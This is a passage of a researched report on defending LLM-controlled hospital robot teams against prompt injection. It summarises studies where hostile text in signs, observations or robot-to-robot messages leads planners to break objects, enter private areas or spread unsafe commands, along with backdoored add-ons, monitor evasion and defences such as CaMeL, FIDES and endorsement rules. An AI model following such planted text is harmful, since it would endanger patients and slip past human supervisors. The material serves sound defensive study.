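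A signature on a soft prompt shows only that the file is the one the supplier delivered, so a file that the supplier delivered with a backdoor would still pass the check. The hospital should know who trained each add-on and on what data, or train it in-house from data it has inspected. An order form with fixed choices for ward, package and deadline would also keep unusual words out of the task text. It wouldn't stop a trigger made of ordinary words, such as "slowly" in the earlier study of poisoned examples, and it doesn't cover text that reaches the planner from signs or memory.

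### What EU law requires

Two EU laws make some of these protections compulsory for manufacturers. One is the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, which applies from January 20, 2027. It requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, does not create a hazard. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to identify its installed safety software and must record evidence of changes to it. Its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks, in proportion to the risks, and losing a wireless control link must not create a hazard.

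The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital elements. It entered into force on December 10, 2024, and its main duties apply from December 11, 2027. Products must then reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must control access, for example through authentication, and protect data, commands, programs and settings against unauthorised changes. Manufacturers must also provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years.

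Manufacturers already have one duty, which took effect on September 11, 2026. When they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The duty also covers products sold before it took effect. A flaw that researchers have only demonstrated, as in Laflamme's case, does not trigger the duty unless there is reliable evidence that someone has used it maliciously.

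The Act also covers remote processing that the product needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer designs it or has it designed under its responsibility. A language model that the hospital rents separately would probably fall outside this definition. The hospital should also take legal advice before it connects its own planner to a robot it has bought. The Machinery Regulation may treat the hospital as the manufacturer, with a manufacturer's duties, if the original manufacturer did not foresee the change and it creates a new hazard that requires further protective measures.

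## Messages from other robots

A certificate can show the medicine robot that a message came from the second robot, but the second robot may be repeating something false that it read on a poster or heard from a visitor. How far the falsehood spreads depends on how the robots share information. In some teams, one planner reads every robot's observations and chooses every robot's actions. In others, each robot has its own planner, and the planners exchange messages in ordinary language. Either kind of team may also have a shared memory that its planner or planners read.

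### One planner for the whole team

*When Prompts Control Robots* (August 2026), by Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi of Northern Arizona University, reports 252 runs of a robot team with one planner in a simulated kitchen. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, controlled the robots. Most conditions had five runs. The robots' main task was to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The attacker wanted them either to break a mug and an egg, which takes two steps, or to put a knife in the microwave, which takes four steps that depend on each other.

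The attacker's text arrived either in the task description (the task channel) or in a robot's list of observations (the observation channel). The researchers typed the text directly into the list of observations, so their success rates are an upper bound for a notice that a camera has to read. The table gives a single robot's mean success, measured as the share of the attacker's steps it completed, across three styles of attack.

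| Channel | Two-step goal | Four-step goal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Observation | 0.63 | 0.15 |

For the two-step goal, a false notice in the kitchen worked about as well as a corrupted order. The channel made a difference mainly when the attacker gave a command with no pretext, which succeeded at a rate of 0.50 on the task channel and 0.20 on the observation channel.

The researchers explain the fall from 0.63 to 0.15 by where the attacker's text goes. Text in the task description reaches the module that divides the work into subtasks, so the robot gets a list of the attacker's steps to follow. They say text in the observations reaches only the module that chooses the next action, which has to keep the sequence going by itself. This doesn't quite fit their later tests, in which the subtask module did write hostile subtasks after reading a robot's observations. Whatever the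 cause, the fall offers a hospital little reassurance, because handing medicine to the wrong person may take only two steps.

In the team tests, the prompt listed a robot called Alice first and one called Bob second. When only Alice's observations contained the false text, Bob carried out at least one of the attacker's actions in all five runs, but Alice carried out none when only Bob's observations contained it. In a team of three, false text in the first robot's observations affected each of the other two in three of five runs, while false text in the last robot's affected neither.

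Bob could act on text he had never seen because a single model call took in both robots' observations and returned an action for each. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the one-way spread to the order of the prompt. They argue that the model has read Alice's text by the time it chooses Bob's action, but chooses Alice's action before it reaches Bob's text. The claim about Alice's action can't be right if all the observations are in the prompt, because a language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything.

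Order could still matter because most language models interpret later text in a prompt in light of earlier text, but not the reverse, so Alice's false text could affect how the model interprets Bob's observations. The model may also have given extra work to Bob, the second robot. When both robots had the false text, Bob averaged 7.2 hostile actions and Alice 2.4. The researchers don't report a test that swapped only the robots' order, which would help to settle the question. They recommend putting robots that read untrusted text at the end of the list, which takes no extra effort, but there is little evidence that it helps.

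The spread also makes the attack harder to trace. When only Alice had the false text, she averaged 0.6 hostile actions and 23.6 useful ones, while Bob averaged 2.0 hostile actions. A program that monitored only the robots' actions would probably have flagged Bob as the source. In 13 of the 30 attacks on teams, the robots achieved the attacker's goal and also finished their own task, so a supervisor who checked only that task would not have noticed the attack.

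### Separate model calls and shared memory

The researchers then gave each robot its own model call, which contained only that robot's observations. When Alice's observations contained false text, the share of runs in which Bob took a hostile action fell from 60% to 0%, and the team's mean attack success fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The 60% came from repeating the condition that had earlier given 100%, so results from five runs can vary a lot (see the section on testing).

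The remaining 0.50 came from Alice, who still followed the text in her own observations. She averaged 4.4 hostile actions, compared with 0.8 when the robots shared a call. When both robots had the false text, Bob acted on it in every run, with or without separate calls. Separate calls therefore keep one robot's observations from reaching another, but they don't make a robot better at resisting text it reads itself.

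The module that assigns subtasks still read every robot's observations, and in three of the five runs with separate calls it put hostile subtasks on Bob's list. Bob ignored them, apparently because they conflicted with the task description in his prompt. This is a good reason to keep the original task description in each robot's prompt, in a field that no other robot can edit.

Hostile content could still pass between the robots through shared memory. In five further runs with text designed to get around the separation, it entered the shared memory every time. It appeared in Bob's stated reasons in four runs and led him to take a hostile action in one. He took that action after his team had finished its task, so ending the robots' authority on completion would have helped. The researchers suggest giving each robot its own memory, though they did not test this and expect it to make coordination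 harder.

A hospital could compromise by letting robots share short entries in a fixed format, like the lift tool's replies, and keeping all other notes private. Each shared entry should name its original source as well as the robot that wrote it. If an entry turns out to be false, the rollback described earlier has to include every robot that read it.

### Separate planners that exchange messages

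In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested teams in which each robot had its own planner. In their attack, InfectBot, the attacker can talk to only one robot and has no access to its software. Once that robot accepts the attacker's instructions, it passes them to its teammates as part of their normal coordination.

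The simulated robots patrolled a warehouse, worked in a hospital or escorted dangerous cargo. In the hospital, the attack sent them into private areas and made them switch on their cameras. Across the tests, Huang and colleagues counted 832 unsafe events. The first robot triggered 320 of these directly, and messages that other robots forwarded triggered the remaining 512, or 61.5%. In 44.2% of the events, the attacker's influence had passed through at least three hops.

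A planner's ability to refuse harmful requests was a poor predictor of how its team would behave. GPT-5.1 scored 100 out of 100 on a test of such refusals, but its team scored 0.62 for infectiousness in the warehouse, only slightly below the 0.69 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Infectiousness runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the other robots went in carrying out the attack, not the share of robots affected, with extra weight for relayed messages.

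Huang and colleagues also call the attack stealthy, reporting scores of up to 0.89. The score is the share of all messages, including the attacker's, that robots send to each other. It rises whenever the robots talk more among themselves, so it doesn't show that a monitor would miss the attack.

Disconnecting the first robot may not stop the spread. *INFA-Guard* (2026) reports that, in tests on text-only agents, other agents kept spreading the false material when a defence dealt only with the original attackers. After three rounds, attack success was 11% higher in one type of attack, and 30% higher in another, than when the defence also dealt with those other agents. A hospital that isolates one robot should therefore also check every robot that received its messages.

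### Who makes the final plan

In *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues from the same group compared three ways of organising a team of robots. The robots either settled everything by exchanging messages, started from a central plan and adjusted it among themselves, or reported to a central planner that made the final plan. An outside attacker could talk to one robot, while an inside attacker controlled one robot and could send messages in its name.

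The two arrangements with a central planner faced the same tasks, so their results are comparable. One task was a warehouse patrol by six ground robots and three drones. The table gives the average number of unsafe actions when the robots' prompts included safety rules. The maximum is nine for the outside attacker and eight for the inside attacker, whose own robot doesn't count. The figures imply five runs per condition.

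| Planner | Outside attacker, robots adjust the plan | Outside attacker, central planner decides | Inside attacker, robots adjust the plan | Inside attacker, central planner decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.8 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.8 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.8 |

Leaving the final plan to the central planner gave strong protection against the outside attacker but helped less consistently against the inside attacker. A central planner that reads all the robots' reports in one prompt also brings back the problem from the Northern Arizona tests, so the hospital would have to protect that prompt.

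Teams that relied entirely on messages between robots had the worst results overall. In 92.9% of outside attacks on them, the first robot passed on the false claim and at least one other robot accepted it. The same happened in 45.5% of outside attacks when robots adjusted a central plan and 30.4% when the central planner decided. But Huang and colleagues tested the message-only teams on three different tasks, so part of this difference may come from the tasks.

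The attacks were usually less effective in the other task shared by the two central-planner arrangements, which required robots to inspect items before handing them over. With GPT-4o and a central planner making the final plan, the outside attacker caused an average of only 0.2 unsafe actions out of 12. Requiring evidence before a handover probably helped.

### Checking the claim as well as the sender

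Huang and colleagues point out that a robot may refuse an unsafe request from a stranger but accept the same content when it arrives as a teammate's progress report. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, because the teammate passes on the stranger's request with an authority the stranger doesn't have.

One defence, the Claim Provenance and Verification (CPV) Gate, examines each message before another robot or the central planner uses it. It records what kind of claim the message makes and looks for supporting evidence, such as a local inspection. It then classifies the claim as verified, contradicted, unverified or in need of a local check. Verified messages pass unchanged. All other messages get a warning that the claim does not prove, for example, that an area is clear or that anyone has approved an action.

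In tests with Qwen3, the average rate of safety violations fell from 70.0% to 36.6%. For message-only teams, it fell from 93.3% to 44.4% against an outside attacker and from 100% to 55.6% against an inside attacker. The smallest improvement, from 66.7% to 54.2%, was against an inside attacker in a team that adjusted a central plan. Each condition had only three runs, and each team arrangement was tested on only one task.

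More than a third of cases still ended in a violation, which is unsurprising because the gate only labels messages and leaves the planner to decide how to respond. The earlier tests with labelled voices had the same weakness. A stricter gate could block unverified claims, but in one condition this would have stopped 101 of 131 messages. The researchers did not test blocking or report how the labels affected ordinary teamwork.

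It seems better to restrict claims according to their use. A robot could read an unverified report that a corridor is crowded, but a program outside the planner would not accept it as authorisation for an action. To make this possible, Huang and colleagues recommend labels that are much like the authority record but also state the claim's role (such as an observation, a suggestion or an approval) and the evidence for it.

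### Agreement when some robots are faulty

Another possible defence is to ask several robots and act only on what they agree on. Computer scientists have studied how to reach such agreement since long before language models. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagine generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some are traitors. A Byzantine participant can behave in any way, including telling others different things. Liu and colleagues recommend in their survey that designers of robot teams assume by default that some robots are Byzantine.

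Three participants can't reliably agree on an order if one of them is a traitor. Lecture notes from Imperial College London show this with a commander and two lieutenants, and the same argument applies to robots. If a coordinator tells robot 1 to go left, and robot 2 reports being told to go right, either robot 2 is lying or the coordinator gave two different orders. Robot 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell which is true. A fourth participant would give it another account to compare.

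In general, $n$ participants can tolerate $f$ faulty ones only if

$$n \ge 3f + 1$$

so a team needs four robots to tolerate one faulty robot and seven to tolerate two. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain the bound by counting replies. Up to $f$ participants may never answer, so the others must be able to proceed with $n - f$ replies. But the silent ones may just be slow, in which case up to $f$ of the replies come from faulty participants. The remaining $n - 2f$ honest replies must outnumber these:

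$$n - 2f > f \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n > 3f$$

The 1982 result assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that it can notice a missing message. Lamport and colleagues show that if the generals can also add unforgeable signatures to their messages, they can agree despite any number of traitors, because a traitor can no longer misquote someone else. On a network where a slow robot looks the same as a silent one, $3f + 1$ participants are still needed, even with signatures.

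Castro and Liskov also assume that participants fail independently, a condition that a robot fleet may easily violate. They advise running different software on each participant if attackers are a concern, but a hospital is more likely to buy seven identical robots with the same planner. Under the formula, that fleet could tolerate two faulty robots, but an attacker could use a single flaw to take control of all seven.

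Planners may also be poor at following an agreement procedure. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents running on two small Qwen3 models had to agree on a number. They sometimes failed even when all the agents were honest, and one Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) is much more optimistic. It describes a method that weights each agent's answer by its confidence, and reports good results even when six in seven agents (85.7%) are faulty. The method relies on the agents' ability to recognise a wrong answer, so this result doesn't overturn the classical bound. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises the method for trusting the confidence each agent reports, since a malicious agent can lie about that as well as its answer. A hospital fleet would be safer if ordinary software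 ran the agreement procedure and planners only supplied information.

### Why several votes may count as one

Even a perfect agreement procedure guarantees only that the honest robots agree. If they have all read the same forged sign, they can follow every rule and still agree on something false. No robot is faulty in the Byzantine sense, so adding more robots doesn't help.

Robots that share a model can have a similar problem, because they tend to misread the same things. If each pair of votes has correlation $\rho$, then $N$ votes are worth only

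$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026). With a correlation of 0.5, ten robots have 1.8 effective votes and a hundred have just under 2. If the correlation is 1, the whole fleet has one vote.

Buying robots with different models would help less than one might hope, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which used votes from 28 models, concludes that shared errors leave some risk of a wrong decision however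 large the committee is. Neither study involved robots.

Voting can work despite correlated errors when a question has many possible wrong answers, as mathematical problems often do, because the mistaken votes are spread among them. But a corridor is either blocked or open, so every mistaken vote goes to the same answer.

### A report that a corridor is blocked

Suppose the medicine robot (robot 1) is about to use corridor B when four robots report that it is blocked. Robots 2, 3 and 4 each read the same printed notice at the corridor's entrance. Robot 5 hasn't been there and is repeating robot 2's message. None of the four detected a barrier. Then robot 6 reports that its range sensor found the corridor clear a minute ago.

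A simple vote is four to one for "blocked". To see how misleading that is, suppose corridor B is blocked 5% of the time, and that such a notice is five times as likely to be there when the corridor is blocked as when it is open. If the robot treats the four reports as independent, the odds that the corridor is blocked are

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 5^4 \approx 33$$

or a probability of about 97%. But there is only one notice, so the correct factor is 5, which gives a probability of 21%. If a clear reading like robot 6's is 20 times as likely when the corridor is open, the probabilities change as follows:

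| How the robot counts the four reports | Before robot 6's reading | After robot 6's reading |
|---|---|---|
| As four independent reports | 97% | 62% |
| As one notice | 21% | 1.3% |

The difference affects what the robot should do. Suppose the long way round adds 120 seconds, and a wasted trip to corridor B adds another 80. If the probability of a blockage is $p$, going to look adds $200p$ seconds on average, which is less than 120 when $p$ is below 60%. A robot that counted four reports would take the long way even after hearing from robot 6, while one that counted a single notice would go and look whether or not it had heard from robot 6.

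The robot can count its sources correctly only if each message includes the origin of its claim. Robots 2, 3 and 4 should each report "text on a sign at the east entrance of corridor B", give the time, and state that they detected no barrier. Software can then recognise that the three reports describe one sign. Robot 5's message should name robot 2 as its source, so that it isn't counted as new evidence. A compromised robot 5 could invent a second sign, but its certificate would still tie all its claims to one robot.

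The hospital's table leads to the same decision without probabilities, because a message from another robot is never enough on its own to change the route. Robot 1 goes to the entrance and checks with its own range sensors. If it detects a barrier, it takes another approved corridor. If robot 6's report of a clear path was false, robot 1 loses 80 seconds but doesn't hit anything.

The limit of one short pause for each place should apply to the whole fleet, and the robots should share the answer the first one gets from staff, so that one notice does not hold up every delivery. If a robot's message also tells its teammates to avoid the corridor, the receiving software should pass on only the observation.

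## Designing the planner to keep instructions apart from observations

The software around the planner has to pass on only the observations in other robots' messages, signs, stored notes and tool replies. Some designs make the planner less likely to follow an attacker's text. Others limit what the robot can do even when the text has completely fooled a model. These give stronger guarantees but leave the robot less able to improvise.

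Almost all the measurements come from software agents, programs that use a language model to handle tasks such as email and bank payments. Many use AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the data the agent reads. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. The results are useful for comparing designs, but they don't predict how well a robot would do, because these agents have no camera and can usually wait.

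### Marked text

The simplest design labels untrusted text inside the prompt. Software puts the words of a sign between special markers, or encodes them to look different from the rest of the prompt, and the standing instructions tell the model to treat such text only as information. This technique, called spotlighting, adds little delay and works with any model, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore commands in the marked text.

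*aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a small test of spotlighting on two current models, with 20 pairs of banking tasks and attacks in each condition. Without a defence, neither model carried out any of the attacks, so spotlighting had nothing to improve. With spotlighting, one model made the payment that the attacker wanted in 2 of the 20 cases, which is too few to show that spotlighting does harm. Steinberg and Gal tested labels on verified and unknown voices, which clearly helped only one model in four. A hospital should therefore measure how marking affects its own planner before relying on it.

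### Models trained to rank their sources

Developers can also train the model to rank its sources in an instruction hierarchy. The developers' standing instructions usually come first, then the user's requests, then everything else the model reads. Developers train the model on examples where these levels conflict, so that it learns to follow the higher one.

Some methods also change how the model receives the text. StruQ uses reserved delimiter tokens to separate instructions from data. Instructional segment embeddings mark each token's level with a learned signal. The software adds this signal, so an attacker can't produce it by printing words on a sign. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines elements of these methods to handle more than the usual three or four levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy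 in LLM Agents* (2026) also works on hierarchies with more levels.

More levels would help a robot with seven sources, but a single ranking of any length fits the hospital's authority table poorly, because authority there depends on the decision. The lift controller outranks the visitor on the choice of lift, but neither can set the destination. A model trained on a single ranking has no way to represent this difference.

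Training has nevertheless made models more resistant to prompt injection. *APPA* (2026) leaves AgentDojo out of its evaluation partly because frontier models now resist the benchmark's standard attacks without added defences. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) still reported 152 successful attacks on an undefended GPT-4o agent.

Resisting well-known attacks is easier than resisting an attacker who studies the defence. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which attacks tailored to the defence got past StruQ combined with an instruction hierarchy 100% of the time, and past 12 other defences with similar ease. The tests in *APPA* used a different benchmark. The attacks in those tests succeeded in 30.0% to 39.5% of cases in control runs that checked whether they worked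 at all.

The paper on multi-level hierarchies also cites evidence that a claim of expertise can override the hierarchy in deployed models. The notes that redirected Samarakoon and colleagues' planners worked similarly, by claiming to come from the operator or a safety procedure. Researchers are still trying to repair these weaknesses. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides training data for frontier models, and *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) diagnoses failures in models that reason before they answer.

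### A restricted reader

Designs that give guarantees assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that apply this principle, all of which leave the agent unable to do arbitrary tasks.

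One of them, the dual LLM pattern, divides the work between two models. The privileged model receives orders and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. For the medicine robot, the privileged model is the planner, and the quarantined model is a reader that looks at signs.

The reader may only answer in a format set by the planner's software, such as yes or no, or a room number from 1 to 400. The software can enforce the format by blocking every token that doesn't fit it while the reader generates its answer. A sign might cause the reader to return the wrong room number, but the planner will never receive a sentence from the reader.

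If the reader can return any of $|V|$ values, the sign can pass at most

$$\log_2 |V|$$

bits of information to the planner. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a room number from 1 to 400 carries about 8.6. Free text has no practical limit. The limit applies to each answer, so a planner that asks a hundred yes-or-no questions about the same sign can receive a hundred bits, and the software should cap the number of questions as well.

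Even a one-bit answer can do a lot of damage. For example, a false yes to "Is this the right patient?" would make the robot deliver medicine to the wrong person. The designer therefore has to consider what the robot would do in response to each possible answer, as well as how many answers there are.

When the robot has to pass on free text, such as a visitor's message for the nurse, the software stores the words in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can order the robot to send "message 3" to the nurse's phone, and ordinary software inserts the words when it sends the message.

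When there are several signs, the map-reduce pattern uses a separate model instance to read each one and return a short answer. Ordinary software then combines the answers. A hostile sign can corrupt the answer about itself, but it can't change how the robot reads the genuine sign beside it, as it could if one model read the whole photograph.

### Fixing the plan before looking

A second pattern, plan-then-execute, fixes the list of actions before the robot reads anything untrusted. Using only the nurse's order, the planner might write four steps: go to the pharmacy, take package 731, go to Ward 4, and hand over the package. Other software then carries out these steps in order, so a poster the robot reads on the way can't add another.

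An attacker can still change the values used in each step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's calendar to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can change the email's text but not its recipient. Likewise, a false label on the pharmacy shelf could make the robot pick up the wrong box even though it follows the plan exactly, so a robot with a fixed plan still needs the checks on false facts.

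This pattern suits robots fairly well because their skills handle much of the uncertainty. The skill "Go to Ward 4", for example, uses live sensor readings to steer around a trolley without a new decision from the planner. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls would complete it whatever the data turned out to be. By their count, this was true of 95% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks but only about 56% of its banking tasks. At the level of skills, a delivery along known corridors is largely data-independent, but tidying a room isn't, because the steps depend on what is lying on the floor.

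In an even stricter pattern, the action selector, the model turns a request into one of a few predefined actions and never receives the result. That could work for a reception robot that only shows visitors to a department. Another pattern, context minimisation, deletes the visitor's words once the software has turned them into a map query, so they can't influence the reply.

An easier step is to switch off the skills that a task doesn't need. A hospital robot delivering linen, for example, doesn't need the skill that opens the medicine drawer. When Costa and colleagues tested a similar filter on software agents, successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. A language model did the filtering in that test, but a hospital could use a fixed list of skills for each type of order.

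### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines a fixed plan with a restricted reader and adds a check on every action. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a limited version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program line by line and calls the quarantined model when the program needs to read something. The interpreter tracks the origins of each value and checks them against a policy before every tool call. For example, the policy might allow only the nurse's order to supply a destination.

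FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planner decide what to do step by step. It labels data and hides untrusted results in variables. The planner can read a hidden variable, but its whole context then becomes untrusted, and the software blocks later actions that require a trusted decision.

The table gives the main AgentDojo results for both systems.

| Defence | Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
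|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | October 2026, GPT-4.1 | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | June 2026 | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| FIDES | May 2025, GPT-4o | 0 | 41.0% to 59.0%, depending on the setting |
| FIDES | February 2026, GPT-5 | 0, by assumption | 57.1% |

The CaMeL results come from *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026), which both present competing defences. *SecureClaw* ran the released CaMeL code through an adapter, so part of the low completion rate may be due to how well the code and adapter fit together. In the *Kairos* test, a less strict defence called Progent completed 82.1% of tasks but let 5.4% of attacks through. CaMeL completed about half as many tasks in that test and let through about a thirteenth as many attacks.

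Costa and colleagues reported zero successful attacks on FIDES in 2025 after manually reviewing the three that AgentDojo had counted and judging that none was a real injection. The 2026 result was also zero, but it follows from the test's design. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the labels were correct and that people would reject harmful actions when asked, so the test doesn't measure how well people do so.

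Kolluri and colleagues also argue that such tables are unfair to FIDES. With GPT-5, an agent without a defence completed 72.3% of the tasks, but only if a person approved every consequential action. Without any approvals, it completed 35.1%, compared with 57.1% for FIDES. Their own design, Prudentia, extends FIDES by giving the planner information about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It completed 72.7%. Across all the tasks it completed, Prudentia needed about 7 approvals, compared with 41 for FIDES.

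Prudentia depends on a capable planner. With GPT-4o, it completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. It also takes more steps. With o4-mini, an average travel task took 12.3 turns, compared with 6.5 for an agent that used labels but didn't hide any data. Each turn is another call to the model, so a robot would spend longer waiting.

*APPA* reports that, on a different benchmark, one version of FIDES finished 35.8% to 45.0% of tasks without a successful attack, while the paper's own system, which helps the agent recover after a blocked action, finished 69.2% to 76.7%. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes another design, which enforces its rules through a programming language's type system and completes about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. Newer designs may therefore reduce the large loss in task completion seen in the early ones.

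### False data and hidden branches

An attacker can also get past a policy by supplying false data that contains no instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against such attacks. Under CaMeL's normal policies, 23.1% of them succeeded, and none did in strict mode.

The two modes treat choices differently. Suppose a program for the medicine robot contains the rule "if the sign says corridor B is closed, use corridor C". The name "corridor C" comes from the hospital's map, so a system that tracks only copied values will label it as trusted. But the robot would go there because of the sign. Strict mode also tracks this indirect influence and would label the choice as untrusted.

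If a hospital robot used strict tracking and treated every choice influenced by a sign as forbidden, it could never respond to a sign. According to the paper, complete policies are also much harder to write for real deployments than for a benchmark.

Even a perfect policy would cover only part of the robot, because Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. The guarantee does not cover a hostile tool description, a planner with a hidden trigger or a visitor who speaks through the nurse's account.

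### Why one camera frame spoils every plan

The rule behind these labels dates from the 1970s, when Kenneth Biba studied how to protect the integrity of data in computer systems: a derived item is no more trustworthy than its least trustworthy input. Earlier sections applied it to summaries and blended notes. Costa and colleagues write it with two labels, $T$ for trusted and $U$ for untrusted. If an item $z$ comes from inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

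$$\ell(z) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \ell(x_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n), \qquad T \sqcup U = U$$

so $z$ is trusted only if every input is. As in a memory rollback, the software counts every input, however little it may have mattered.

A rule that labels everything derived from untrusted data as untrusted severely restricts a robot. Anyone can put something in front of the camera, so every frame is untrusted. The robot derives its world state from the frames and its plan from the world state, so both are untrusted too. If the policy requires a trusted plan for every consequential action, the robot may not take any such action once it has used its camera.

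Software agents have a milder version of this problem. An email assistant can still finish tasks that don't require reading a stranger's message, but a robot has to observe its surroundings for almost everything it does. Even so, when Costa and colleagues gave a simple GPT-4o agent labels and policies but no way to hide untrusted data from its planner, the share of Slack tasks it completed fell from 93.3% to 20.0%, and the share of banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5%. Reading one untrusted message was often enough to block the rest of the task.

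Fixed plans and restricted readers keep some of this information from the planner. But the robot must still respond to its surroundings, so somebody has to decide which influences to allow.

### Endorsement as the way out

Endorsement makes that decision explicit by requiring a check. The check can be a comparison with a second source, such as the range sensor that earlier confirmed a sign about a closed corridor. It can also be a person's approval or a limit on the values the item can take.

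In FIDES, a policy can allow an action to depend on a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text, on the grounds that one bit is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that checks email for a meeting request. The planner receives only the answer to whether there is one, and the quarantined model extracts the date and names separately.

Prudentia lets the planner ask a person to endorse a whole document. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This avoids many interruptions, but the endorsed text then counts as trusted for everything that follows. For a robot, a narrower endorsement seems safer. If a nurse confirms a sign's statement that corridor B is closed, the robot should trust only that statement, and only for choosing its route, because she may not have read the rest of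 the sign.

An endorsement is only as reliable as the check behind it. For example, a sensor with the same fault as the camera would confirm a false claim. Each endorsement rule should therefore specify the evidence it requires, the one field it may change, and how long the result remains valid.

### A sign that can choose between four routes

Suppose the nurse orders package 731 to Ward 4, and the hospital's map software lists four approved routes from the pharmacy: A, B, C and D. They start at the same junction and take 4, 5, 6 and 9 minutes. The planner writes its program before the robot leaves:

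```
route = "A"
take(order.package)
route = read_sign(choices = ["A", "B", "C", "D"], current = route)
go_to(order.destination, via = route)
hand_over(order.package, order.recipient)
```

The package, the destination and the recipient all come from the nurse's order. A quarantined vision model reads any sign at the junction and returns one of the four letters. If the model finds no sign, can't read the sign or returns anything else, the software keeps the current route.

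Now suppose that an attacker has hung a forged sign there, and that it completely controls the reader's answer. The attacker can make the robot take any of the four routes, which is a choice of

$$\log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits}$$

per reading. The sign has no way to name a different ward, because none of the reader's answers can reach that field. If the attacker prints a long and convincing explanation of why Ward 4 has moved, the reader may believe it, but the program will still receive one letter.

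That letter is labelled untrusted, so a strict policy would block the journey. The hospital therefore writes an endorsement rule that lets a route letter from the sign reader set the route for this journey and nothing else. Since the authority table doesn't let a sign change the route on its own, the rule also requires the range sensors to detect a barrier on the current route. The two-bit limit doesn't depend on this second check, so it would hold even if the attacker pushed a trolley across the corridor to make the sign look genuine.

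The limit applies to each reading, so ten readings allow up to 20 bits, or about a million different sequences of routes. Every sequence still leads to Ward 4, but a series of forged signs could send the robot back and forth for most of the night. If the software allows only one reading per delivery, at the junction, a forged sign can at worst replace a 4-minute route with a 9-minute one.

Someone has to make sure that all four routes are acceptable, because the attacker may pick the worst. A route through the public entrance hall may be fine for linen but not for controlled drugs. If "no change" were a fifth answer with its own effect on the program, the attacker would control $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. The robot should also read at a set point, so that an attacker can't gain extra influence by choosing when it reads.

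### When nobody foresaw the hazard

Suppose a pipe bursts just past the junction, on a stretch of floor that all four routes share. A cleaner writes a sign warning that the floor is flooded and there is a live cable in the water, with an instruction to use the garden door. Every answer the reader can give sends the robot into the water, which the range sensors may not detect.

A porter would read the sign and walk round through the garden, and a planner that could read the whole sign and make a new plan would quite possibly do the same. The restricted planner lacks the ability it needs here, because nobody put "flood" or "garden door" on the list.

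Adding a "none of these" answer recovers some of what was lost. The robot would then stop at a safe distance and send a photograph to staff, who could issue a new signed order through the garden. A forger could use this to summon staff, which is a nuisance but much less dangerous than being able to direct the robot. The reader may also fail to recognise that the sign is about something unusual.

FIDES suggests a more flexible arrangement. The robot could show the planner the whole sign and then treat the planner's context as untrusted. In that state, the planner could make the robot back away, wait or call for help, but couldn't send it along a new route or open the drawer. The planner could also draft a new plan and send it to the nurse with the photograph. Her approval would cover only that plan. The hospital would keep much of the language model's ability to cope with surprises, while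 a person would still decide whether the robot follows a new plan.

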